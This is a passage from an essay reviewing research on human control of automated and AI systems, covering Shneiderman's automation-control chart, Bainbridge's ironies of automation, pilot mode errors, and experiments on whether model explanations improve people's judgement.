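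Research on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can label, supports the same conclusion. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared 90 of them and found almost no relation between how easy their features were to interpret and how useful they were for steering the model. The correlation was −0.07, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. One possible problem, described in the subtitle of *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), is that a label may name the situation in which a feature becomes active rather than what the feature causes. A feature that becomes active whenever people discuss poverty might not make the answers any more or less suited to someone with little money, so its label could mislead a user who turned it down to change the answers.

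One way around the problem is to let people edit the model's input. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) presents a chat program in which users can correct an earlier message, add a requirement to it, or delete parts of the conversation that are no longer relevant. Because the chatbot works from that text, users know they are changing something it uses. They still don't know how much any sentence affects its response, so editing gives them reliable control but little explanation.

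### Faults that users can find but not repair

A woman who used TalkTuner got better answers after she set her gender to male. She said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer didn't match her own profile. Three other participants got more detailed answers after making the same change. TalkTuner's panel gave the woman insight into the chatbot and a working control, but she had to misdescribe herself to get the better answers. The bias remained for other women who used the model and for anyone without a panel. Only the developers could remove it, by retraining the model or changing how it uses gender.

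Pinning a value can also be unpleasant, even when the value is accurate. One participant pointed out that someone with little money may not enjoy having to tell a chatbot so. The people a system misjudges most often also have to make the most corrections.

Seeing a fault doesn't always lead people to correct it. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn asked people to write instructions for emotional support chatbots. Participants misjudged how strongly their instructions would bring out 11 of 15 traits. Some participants had a chart of the predicted traits, which changed when they rewrote their instructions. They trusted their chatbots more than participants without the chart did, but they didn't revise their designs any differently.

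### What it takes to act on a correction

A correction must change more than the user's own screen to fix a fault for everyone. Labarta and colleagues describe the explanation system this requires, which has five parts: the interface, the services that compute explanations, the models, the stored data, and a layer that coordinates the others and enforces the rules. Every new action that the interface offers users needs a matching capability in the parts behind it.

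If the loan officer crosses out the car loan, the interface has to send her change to the same version of the model that refused the customer. That model has to score the application again, while the data store keeps both the old and new figures. The coordinating layer checks that she has permission to make the change and records that she made it. Slow explanations have to be computed in the background or in advance so that the screen stays responsive. The bank must also be able to replace its model or explanation method without rebuilding everything else, and to serve an auditor and hundreds of loan officers at once.

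Labarta and colleagues would let developers see inside the model, which they need to do to debug it, and give ordinary users a selected explanation. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs. If 40 loan officers cross out a paid-off car loan in the same month, the bank could learn from those logs that its credit data is out of date. Someone at the bank would still have to read them and have the authority to get the data fixed.

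## Whether high automation can go with high human control

A bank that acted on its loan officers' corrections would give them more control over software that still made most decisions by itself. Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale cannot represent that combination because it treats more automation as less human control. The Society of Automotive Engineers built the same trade-off into its six levels for self-driving cars, and Shneiderman repeated it in his own textbook. In 2020, he instead proposed a chart with two axes, one for how much the computer does and the other for how much control people have. For complicated tasks, he wants designers to aim for high levels of both.

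The main objection to his view predates his chart. It holds that people who stop doing a task lose the skill, attention and knowledge they would need to control it, and that a designer can't restore these by adding controls. If this is right, an operator may be unable to take over when a system fails, however many controls it has.

### Four versions of a pain-relief pump

Shneiderman explains the chart with a device that gives morphine to patients after surgery.

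| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, within fixed limits | The patient squeezes a trigger, and the pump uses sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose |
| Low human control | A drip delivers a fixed amount | The pump varies the dose by time of day, activity and readings from body sensors |

A drip delivers painkiller regardless of how the patient feels. A pump that chooses doses by itself does a little better, but its sensors can't measure perceived pain. The patient knows when it hurts, so a patient-controlled pump gives her a trigger for doses. Because she could give herself too much, the pump blocks further doses for a lockout period, typically 6 to 10 minutes, and caps the total over one to four hours.

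Suppose each squeeze delivers 1 milligram, the lockout is 10 minutes and the cap is 20 milligrams in four hours. A patient who squeezes as often as the pump allows will reach the cap after a little over three hours and then has to wait.

In the version with both high automation and high control, the pump also explains to the patient how it works and why it limits the medicine. A control centre monitors hundreds of pumps, deals with power failures and collects data to improve the next model.

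This patient may not have as much control as the one with the plain trigger. She still decides when to take a dose, but the pump now does more to determine its size. In return, she gets an explanation and the hospital staff get a way to supervise. The design's place on the chart therefore depends on whose control one counts. Shneiderman does not report any test of the design.

His example of a phone camera is more convincing. The phone sets the focus and exposure, compensates for shaking hands and shows the picture before the user takes it. If it has focused on a bush, the user can refocus by tapping the person behind it on the screen. With such a camera, Wexelblat could have seen that the poster was in focus and tapped the stage instead. Automation and control both increase here, but photography is an easy case, since the user sees the result at once and a bad picture does no harm.

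### Airbags, pianos and ovens

Shneiderman doesn't think every system should combine high automation with high human control. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, and a pacemaker can't wait for instructions. Such devices have high automation and low control, and he says they need extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. People play the piano or ride a bicycle partly for the pleasure of mastering it, so he would keep control high and automation low for these activities. Clocks and mousetraps are low on both.

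He also warns against going too far in either direction. He quotes the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 and warned against introducing automation "because we can" without enough thought for the people using it. He thinks the name "Autopilot" may have encouraged drivers to pay less attention.

Too much human control lets people make deadly mistakes. Shneiderman therefore approves of ignition locks that test a driver's breath and oven doors that stay shut above 600°F. On some aircraft, pilots can't reverse the engines' thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. Each of these devices takes an option away from the operator, so he evidently uses "high" control to mean less than the maximum.

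### The ironies of automation

The classic argument that automation undermines control comes from *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). The paper is mainly about chemical plants and other industrial settings where a computer ran the process and an operator watched for trouble. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible. Operators are left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and the designer may have given little thought to helping them with those.

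One such task is taking over when the computer fails. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with very few adjustments, whereas a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. The skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent a long time watching the computer may perform like a beginner. The operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling.

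The operator will also know too little about what the plant is doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must respond to an alarm at once has had no such preparation.

Watching an automated system for trouble is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can detect trouble instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some managers made operators write down readings to keep the operators alert, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

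Even an alert operator can't check every decision. If the company installed the computer because it weighs more factors than a person can, faster and more accurately, the operator can't verify its answers as it works. At best, she can judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called monitoring such a system "an impossible task".

Her paper reviews other people's research and contains no new experiment, but later accidents have fitted the pattern. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* gives the example of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After the plane detected faulty airspeed readings, its automatic system handed control to the crew, and the plane stalled. The official French investigation listed the lack of any training in flying by hand at high altitude as a contributing cause. This means the pilots had never practised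 the skill, rather than forgotten it, but regular practice would address both problems.

Bainbridge suggested remedies that a supporter of Shneiderman could adopt. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. Computers should fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault hides it until it is beyond control. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, which is close to what Shneiderman says about airbags. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

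But practice costs money, and trainers can't simulate unforeseen faults. Operators of the best automated plants may need the most training, because they get the least experience of trouble. Shneiderman acknowledges that fading skills and wandering attention remain difficult problems, and his chart doesn't resolve them.

Bainbridge cites some evidence that high automation can go with high human control. In a preliminary study, Ekkers and colleagues found that operators of more controllable processes had less stress and better health, whether they controlled the process by hand or through adequate automatic equipment. This was only a correlation, but it suggests that an operator can experience an automated plant as controllable.

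### Losing track of the mode

More options for controlling a system can also make it harder to control. Flight computers let pilots choose among many modes, each suited to a different situation. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the world did we ever get into that mode?*, point out that this flexibility requires the pilot to know more about the system, choose the right mode and keep track of which mode the automation is in. They drew on a series of studies of pilots in airliners with "glass cockpits", where computer screens replace many of the dials.

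*Mode Error in Supervisory Control* defines a mode error as an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the device is in another. The error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a device that interprets the same input differently depending on the mode.

Suppose a pilot wants to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees and dials in 3.3, but the autopilot is in a mode where that means 3,300 feet per minute. At a ground speed of 150 knots, this is almost four times as fast as the pilot intended, since a 3.3-degree descent would be about 880 feet per minute. The autopilot has followed the pilot's input exactly, and the pilot could correct the mistake in a moment if he noticed it.

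Pilots surprised by their cockpit automation have asked "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" A typical complaint was "I know there is some way to get it to do what I want." These pilots had plenty of controls but didn't understand the system well enough to use them. Barshi writes that aviation still struggles with these surprises, decades after researchers first described them.

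Shneiderman would reply that an autopilot like this fails his test, because he wants systems to be comprehensible and predictable as well as controllable. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) gives that reply some support. It reviews 17 experiments on showing operators what an automated system was doing, and often why and what it would do next. Operators who had this information tended to be more aware of the situation and to perform better. It didn't add to their mental workload when they were supervising the system or responding to its proposals.

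The results varied between tasks, and about half of the experiments were on military work. Still, a designer can show pilots what the autopilot will do next without making it do any less. High automation therefore need not keep people from knowing what a machine will do, although that knowledge is only part of being able to control it.

### What happens when the automation fails

Christopher Wickens, Linda Onnasch and others predict that more automation will improve results while the automation works but make them worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, they describe a 2014 meta-analysis in which several of them tested the idea on 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

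The meta-analysis ranked the systems within each experiment from least to most automated, then calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking of the results. A correlation of +1 means that the results always rose with more automation, and −1 means that they always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
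| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 |

All of these except the fall in workload were statistically significant, and workload only just missed.

The effect looked strongest where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the correlation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure seems to come from only two experiments, because the other four didn't measure performance after a breakdown. The researchers thought that people stay aware of the situation when they choose the actions themselves. Hospital software would make the same change if it went from warning about sepsis to ordering antibiotics.

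Rankings also don't show how much worse people did. Most of the participants were students. The researchers found no sign that clearer displays reduced the harm, but with so few experiments they could easily have missed an effect.

The meta-analysis can't settle the dispute with Shneiderman, mainly because it placed every system on a single scale, where more automation meant by definition that the machine did more of the task and the person did less. The results are a good reason to worry about ordinary automation, but they can't show what would happen if a designer raised automation and human control together.

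Experiments with professionals have had different results. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied licensed crews who followed operating procedures with different amounts of computer help in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews' awareness rose with more automation, and the researchers found no loss of performance when something failed.

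Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. A valve in the plant didn't close, but the computer aid kept working, and one would expect a working aid to help people deal with a broken valve. The measure of awareness was whether operators knew which readings were important, which they could know without knowing what the readings were. The study had only eight crews in each condition and no measure of normal performance, and the operators' own ratings suggested that more automation did leave them out of touch.

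The objection about the valve is hard to answer. But Jamieson and Skraaning, responding to another critic, reasonably questioned whether anyone can predict performance in a complex system from experiments on simpler ones. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues studied another complex control task and found that operators reported the least workload at the highest level of automation, even during disruptions. Their performance was also most consistent at that level.

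In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students direct simulated air traffic in three half-hour sessions. For half of the students, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft that were at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether the two aircraft would come too close. For the others, the software itself detected real conflicts and moved one aircraft up 1,000 feet. The experimenters made both versions miss the same 6 of 30 conflicts.

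Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer than the other group to fix the conflicts the automation missed. In the simulation, an aircraft flying at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the minimum separation of 5 miles. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they fixed. One drawback of keeping people involved was that the group with less automation raised more false alarms.

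Students were also less likely to fix a conflict when they felt more overloaded or tired than usual. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that software could take on more of the work at such times and hand some back later. Johnson, in *Teaming with Technology*, pooled studies of automation that adapts in this way and found lower workload, with moderate gains in performance and safety. Designers of such systems don't have to choose one level of automation and accept its drawbacks all day. But operators then have to keep track of the current level, which could add a new source of the mode errors Sarter and Woods describe.

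We can't assume that these results apply directly to chatbots. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, points out that the classic effects were found in trained operators doing limited tasks. Most people who use generative AI have no training in supervising it, and they ask it to do almost anything. Pak considers it an open question whether the effects would be stronger, weaker or different for them.

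### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. MCAS was designed to do this when the plane's angle to the oncoming air became too steep. Shneiderman uses MCAS as his main example of excessive automation, but he describes two kinds of fault that need different remedies.

The engineering fault was that MCAS depended on a single angle sensor, so one wrong reading could activate it. No display or training would have prevented that. Engineers could have made the software compare readings from two sensors and switch itself off when the readings disagreed, without changing how much control the pilots had.

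The other fault was that pilots didn't know enough about MCAS. According to Shneiderman, the designers believed that the system could not fail, so the manual didn't mention it and pilots weren't trained to switch to manual control. There was a way to override MCAS, but a pilot whose plane kept diving first had to work out that an unfamiliar program was responsible.

Shneiderman's account is brief and cites press coverage of the crashes rather than the accident investigations, but it still shows why "too much automation" is a poor diagnosis. MCAS did one small job. It was dangerous because it did that job at the top of the ten-level scale, relying on one sensor and acting without asking or telling anyone.

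The crashes don't settle the larger dispute either, because neither crew had trained with MCAS. Shneiderman can argue that pilots who knew about the system and had trained with it would have stopped it. Bainbridge's supporters can answer that even trained pilots would have had to diagnose a rare fault under extreme pressure.

### What each side means by control

Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for several things. A passenger in a self-driving car could have control in at least four senses:

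| Kind of control | In the car | What it demands of her |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | She chooses the destination | Knowing where she wants to go |
| Adjusting limits | She sets a top speed | Knowing what the setting affects |
| Approving steps | She confirms each overtaking manoeuvre | Attention whenever the car asks |
| Taking over | She grabs the wheel when the car fails | Driving skill and awareness of the road, within seconds |

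Setting goals and limits can easily go with high automation. Many of Shneiderman's examples are of this kind. People in a lift choose a floor, watch the display and leave everything else to the machine. No one expects them to take over if the cable breaks, because the lift has triply redundant safety systems.

Bainbridge's operators had to take over from the automation. Automation seems to erode this kind of control, which depends on practice and on knowing what has just happened. Shneiderman's account of lifts and Bainbridge's account of chemical plants are therefore compatible. The two accounts conflict over systems like airliners, where people set the goals and also have to step in during an emergency.

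A related idea, "meaningful human control", came out of the debate about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, acknowledge that the term has no universally accepted definition. They say people should set an AI system's goals and have the final say over crucial decisions. They would let AI decide alone in low-risk work, make supervised proposals when the risk is moderate, and only assist people when it is high. This last rule is closer to the older view than to Shneiderman's, because it limits automation where mistakes would do the most harm.

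Shneiderman himself says that researchers need objective measures of control and automation for different tasks. Without them, his claim is hard to test, because he can say that users had enough control whenever a highly automated system succeeds and too little whenever it fails.

*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* describes how psychologists measure felt control by asking people to rate their experience of controlling their own actions and, through them, events. But a person can feel in control of something she can't affect. A more useful measure might be how often operators get the result they intended in the time available. For example, researchers could ask a controller where she wants an aircraft to go, then count how often she gets it there while the automation is running.

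### Tools or teammates

The two sides also disagree about whether designers should think of computers as teammates. Shneiderman opposes the idea. He thinks designers who give it up are more likely to use what computers do unusually well, such as sensing and calculation, and that people should remain responsible for the results. He prefers to talk of "supertools", "active appliances" and devices that people operate from a distance.

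In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) want machines to be good "team players". They argue that ordinary rules for usable software cover simple actions and responses but give little help when a person and a machine have to work together to notice a problem, make sense of it and adapt. They reviewed 120 articles, drew up rules for designers and revised them twice using comments from practitioners.

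Their advice is closer to Shneiderman's than the word "team" suggests. They want alarms to be easy to tell apart and readings to appear in context. For example, a marathon runner's resting heart rate may be low enough to set off a hospital alarm repeatedly, but staff who can see his normal rate will know that the threshold is wrong for him. They also tell designers to make machines defer to people and be no more assertive than necessary, and Shneiderman could accept all of these recommendations for a tool.

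Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, proposes a compromise in which AI can be both a tool and a collaborator, as long as people lead and have ultimate authority. This addresses the worry about authority but not the one about responsibility, because a program can't answer for a mistake as a human colleague can. Practitioners who tried the team-player rules gave opinions on the rules' wording and usefulness, but the study didn't measure whether people worked better with the resulting designs, or whether calling software a teammate made them check it less.

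### Interrupting the automation for a moment

Thomas Herrmann, who studies information systems at Ruhr University Bochum, makes a more specific proposal for keeping people in control in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026). He wants users to be able to change an automated system's behavior temporarily or in a single case, while the system stays on in the background and then takes over again.

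Herrmann contrasts this with an emergency stop. Some trucks have an assistant that brakes when another vehicle gets too close. It may brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway just ahead, so some drivers switch it off and then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann would give them a button that suspends the assistant for a set time, after which it would come back on by itself and signal that it had done so.

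An intervention can also be more precise. A driver whose car is parking itself could pause it while children walk past. If she sees the car is about to roll over the ground around a tree, she could steer briefly or tell it to turn earlier than usual.

Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by how much planning they take:

1. Pausing the system or rejecting its decision.
2. Taking over in detail, or changing one decision.
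3. Changing a threshold or rule for the present case.
4. Changing something to see what happens.
5. Changing how the system will treat certain future cases.
6. Changing several connected processes while watching for side effects.

He derived these levels from a theory of how people plan actions and hasn't tested them empirically.

Interventions are supposed to be exceptions. If drivers press the button at every motorway entrance, the manufacturer should reprogram the assistant, perhaps to suspend itself there and sound a warning. A record of interventions would therefore help engineers find faults, much like the record of loan officers' corrections.

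This fits Shneiderman's chart well, because the automation does nearly all the work and the user can still change its course. It also avoids some of the problems that Bainbridge described, since a driver who pauses a parking manoeuvre needs little practice and loses little if she is wrong. But she has to notice the children, and interventions work best when something easily visible prompts them. They don't help an operator who has stopped paying attention and doesn't know that the automation is failing.

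A temporary setting also adds a mode. If the truck's assistant turns back on while cars are still joining the motorway, the driver may get the sudden braking he was trying to avoid. Herrmann wants the system to show clearly when it has resumed, and its designers would have to test whether drivers notice.

### An experiment that would separate the two views

To find out who is right about taking over, researchers would have to vary automation and control separately. They could adapt the air traffic study by Griffiths and colleagues, using professional controllers instead of students. As in the original experiment, the software would either highlight possible conflicts or move aircraft by itself.

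Half of the controllers with each version could only step in by hand after noticing a problem. The other half would see each planned instruction and the reason for it a few seconds in advance. They could also change the safety margin or stop the software from dealing with one pair of aircraft for two minutes. Both versions would sometimes miss a conflict or create one.

The table uses invented times for fixing these failures:

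| | Stepping in by hand only | Extra controls, if the older view is right | Extra controls, if Shneiderman is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software highlights conflicts | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Software moves aircraft | 32 seconds | 32 seconds | 20 seconds |

On the older view, the 12-second delay remains no matter what controls people have. If Shneiderman is right, good controls remove the delay, and the more automated version still does better while the automation is working. If good controls only cut the delay to 6 seconds, each view would be partly right.

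The researchers would need to record how often controllers used the extra controls. If controllers reviewed every instruction before letting it through, they would in effect have lowered the level of automation, and a fast response would not be evidence that high automation and high control can go together. Another group should see the planned instructions but have no extra controls, to separate the effect of information from the effect of control.

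Such a study would be expensive because it would need many participants. If controllers varied as much as the students did, it would need about 600 people in the four main groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two predictions. Having each person work under every condition would reduce that number considerably. But a study lasting one afternoon would be too short to show whether skills fade. To test that, the researchers would have to have controllers use one version for several months and then make it fail.

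## Whether seeing how a model works improves judgement

Controllers who see the reason for each planned instruction may not get any better at noticing a bad one. Seeing how a model works could improve three abilities that people often confuse: predicting the model's output, following it when it is right, and noticing when it is wrong. A loan officer who knows that her bank's software deducts 20 points for each existing loan can predict that it will refuse a customer with four loans. But she may still override sound refusals or fail to notice that the software has counted one loan twice.

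Appropriate reliance requires the second and third abilities, and correcting a system's mistakes requires the third. Researchers seldom test any of this on people. According to the title of a paper cited in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), under 1% of explainable-AI papers validate explainability with humans.

### Pricing apartments with a visible model

The most careful test of all three abilities is in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people. The researchers preregistered the experiments, publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a model.

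Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. Some people had a model that used only two of these facts, and others had one that used all eight. Half of each group could see the model's coefficients, the fixed amounts by which it multiplies each fact, while the other half saw only its answer. The researchers built the models so that, after rounding, both gave the same price for all but one of the apartments. Any difference in behaviour therefore came almost entirely from how the model looked. This was the two-feature model:

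price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The model prices a 788-square-foot apartment with one bathroom at $878,000. The researchers also invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms to make the model err. The model prices this apartment at $1,516,000, of which $700,000 comes from the two extra bathrooms.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. They then worked through 12 more, the last of which was invented. For each of the 12, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

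People who could see the two-feature model were by far the best at guessing their model's predictions. Those who could see the eight-feature model were the worst, with an average error $129,000 larger. But on ordinary apartments, people who could see the two-feature model did not follow it significantly more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model followed theirs, even though everyone would have been more accurate on average by copying the model. The average error of the groups' own price estimates differed by at most $16,000, on apartments that sold for an average of $1.2 million.

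Seeing the model's coefficients made people worse at catching its mistake on the three-bathroom apartment, the opposite of what Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected. People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients priced the apartment at $1.48 million on average, almost exactly what the model predicted. Across both models, people who saw the coefficients stayed about $37,000 closer to the inflated price than people who didn't, according to the paper's variance figures.

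A real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted a price of $1.19 million. People who had a model priced this apartment less accurately than people who had none, and those who could see the model's coefficients were even less accurate.

New York prices are unusual, so participants might have trusted the model only because they did not know what an apartment there should cost. The second experiment tested this on 750 new people by dividing all the prices by ten. The results were nearly the same.

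### Why visible coefficients hid the mistake

The third experiment changed the order of events. A thousand people priced all 12 apartments before they knew there would be a model, then saw its predictions and revised their prices. This let the researchers calculate the weight each person gave to the advice:

weight of advice = |revised price − first price| ÷ |model's price − first price|

Someone who first estimates $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and revises to $1 million has moved halfway, which gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. Again, the weight people gave to the visible two-feature model did not differ significantly from the weight they gave to the hidden eight-feature one. But this time, people who saw the coefficients were no worse at catching the three-bathroom mistake.

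The researchers suggested two possible reasons. One was that people who had already priced the apartment had studied its layout, so the coefficients could no longer distract them from it. The other was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people set their own price with their guess at the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who could see the coefficients guessed the prediction well, so the number on their screen was far too high. Those who couldn't see them often assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower, which happened to help them set a better price.

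The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed that anchor by not asking anyone to guess the model's prediction. When an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, half of the participants saw a red message asking them to take this into account. Among those who didn't get the message, people who saw the coefficients again did worse, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation. The difference disappeared among those who got the message.

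The table gives the main results in standard deviations, a measure of how much participants differed from one another. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.

| Experiment | Predicting the model (visible two-feature model against the rest) | Following it on ordinary apartments (visible two-feature against hidden eight-feature) | Catching the three-bathroom mistake (visible against hidden) |
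|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 better | No significant difference | 0.19 worse |
| 2 | 0.98 better | No significant difference | 0.34 worse |
| 3: own price first | Not measured | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 4: no warning | Not measured | Not reported | 0.37 worse |
| 4: with warning | Not measured | Not reported | No significant difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the harm to information overload, which is plausible but not proven. The fourth experiment suggests that attention matters, but people can lose attention for reasons other than overload. The visible model in that experiment consisted of only two coefficients and a subtraction. People may instead have found the price more convincing because they could follow the calculation that produced it, and a warning would have weakened that effect too. The researchers didn't interview participants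 or track what they looked at, so their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Trying out inputs

Participants in the apartment study could read the coefficients but not experiment with them. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared interactive and static displays of an algorithm that sorted applicants to a master's programme into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. Some participants could change an applicant's test scores and other attributes and watch the decision change, much as Shneiderman's mortgage sliders would allow. Others could only browse 20 fixed applicants. Half of each group also saw a bar chart of how the attributes added up to the decision. A separate group saw only a list of the attributes.

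The 199 participants then answered 12 questions about the algorithm, such as which of two changes would help an applicant more. They also rated their trust in the algorithm from 1 to 7.

| Display | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Fixed applicants | 5.2 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Fixed applicants and chart | 6.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Adjustable applicant | 6.9 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
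| Adjustable applicant and chart | 7.5 | 11.9 | 4.5 |

Being able to change an applicant's inputs added about two correct answers, and seeing the chart added about one. Participants who could change the inputs also felt that they understood the algorithm better, but the chart had no such effect. Participants with both features took more than twice as long as the group with the list, so some of their advantage may come from studying the algorithm for longer.

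None of the displays changed how much people trusted the algorithm. Several participants objected to a machine making admissions decisions at all, and one wanted to "sell my case to the admissions officer directly". People can hold that objection however well they understand the algorithm. Designers also shouldn't treat unchanged trust scores as a failure, because a person who understands a poor algorithm ought to trust it less.

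These results support the claim that prospective interfaces help people learn how a model behaves. But Cheng and colleagues tested only whether people could predict the algorithm, which visible coefficients had also helped people do in the apartment experiments. They did not test whether participants could spot a wrong admission decision.

### Explanations that persuade

By 2020, many experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in these experiments tended to be more accurate alone than the people it was helping. In one experiment, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, people with the AI's help about 75%, and the AI alone 87%. When an AI is that far ahead, an explanation can raise people's accuracy just by getting them to agree with the AI more often.

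For a fairer test, Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. People and the AI could then correct some of each other's mistakes, and people would gain little accuracy by always agreeing with the AI. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI.

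On all three tasks, people using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance further. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

This differs from the apartment experiments, where seeing the model did not make people follow it more closely on ordinary cases. The difference may come from the kind of explanation, since a coefficient describes a rule that applies to every apartment, while highlighted words support one particular answer. If a review opens with praise and ends in disappointment, highlighting the praise gives a hurried reader a reason to stop reading there. Both kinds of explanation still left people more likely to accept a mistake. Mishra and colleagues found the same effect when they showed the agreement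 between assessments to people pricing used cars.

### What the meta-analyses add

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people working with AI first to people working alone, and then to either people or AI alone, whichever performed better. The second comparison is the harder test, since an organisation that cares only about performance could use the better of the two.

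The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text or images, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the numbers, and they will keep adding new studies. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations.

| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
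| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Link with explanations | None significant | Larger gains over people alone |

The overall pattern is the same with newer technology and an almost completely new set of studies. AI helps people, but on average people and AI together still do worse than the better of the two alone. The larger loss in 2026 doesn't show that combinations have got worse, because the margins of error overlap and the 2026 figure comes from only 54 experiments.

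In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had so little effect that they suggested researchers shift their attention elsewhere. In their 2026 analysis, however, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone than experiments without one (p = 0.002). This is the best recent evidence that explanations help, but it comes from comparing different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many such links without correcting for the number of tests, and they call the analysis exploratory.

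More importantly, if the AI is usually right, explanations that simply persuade people to follow it would also help them do better than they would alone. The researchers report no similar link between explanations and a person with AI outperforming whichever of the two does better alone. A language model's explanation may also differ from a list of coefficients. It typically offers facts and arguments about the task, which can help a person even if they reveal little about how the model reached its answer.

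Both meta-analyses suggest that the results depend heavily on whether people or the AI are better at the task. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people working with an AI did better than either alone when people were the more skilled (+0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was (−0.54). One experiment tested two tasks with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on both. People scored 81% alone at classifying birds and 90% with the AI. At detecting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI's advice. If so, training may help people detect errors more than any display would.

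### Whether the experiments were fair to explanations

Most of these participants were amateurs, as defenders of explanations can point out, but the evidence that expertise helps is mixed. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people recruited from online job sites benefited less from AI than other participants did, and van de Merwe and colleagues found that operators supervising automation tended to perform better when they could see what it was doing. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists over-trusted and misused tools for interpreting models. In the admissions study, having a degree or technical knowledge didn't change how much the displays helped.

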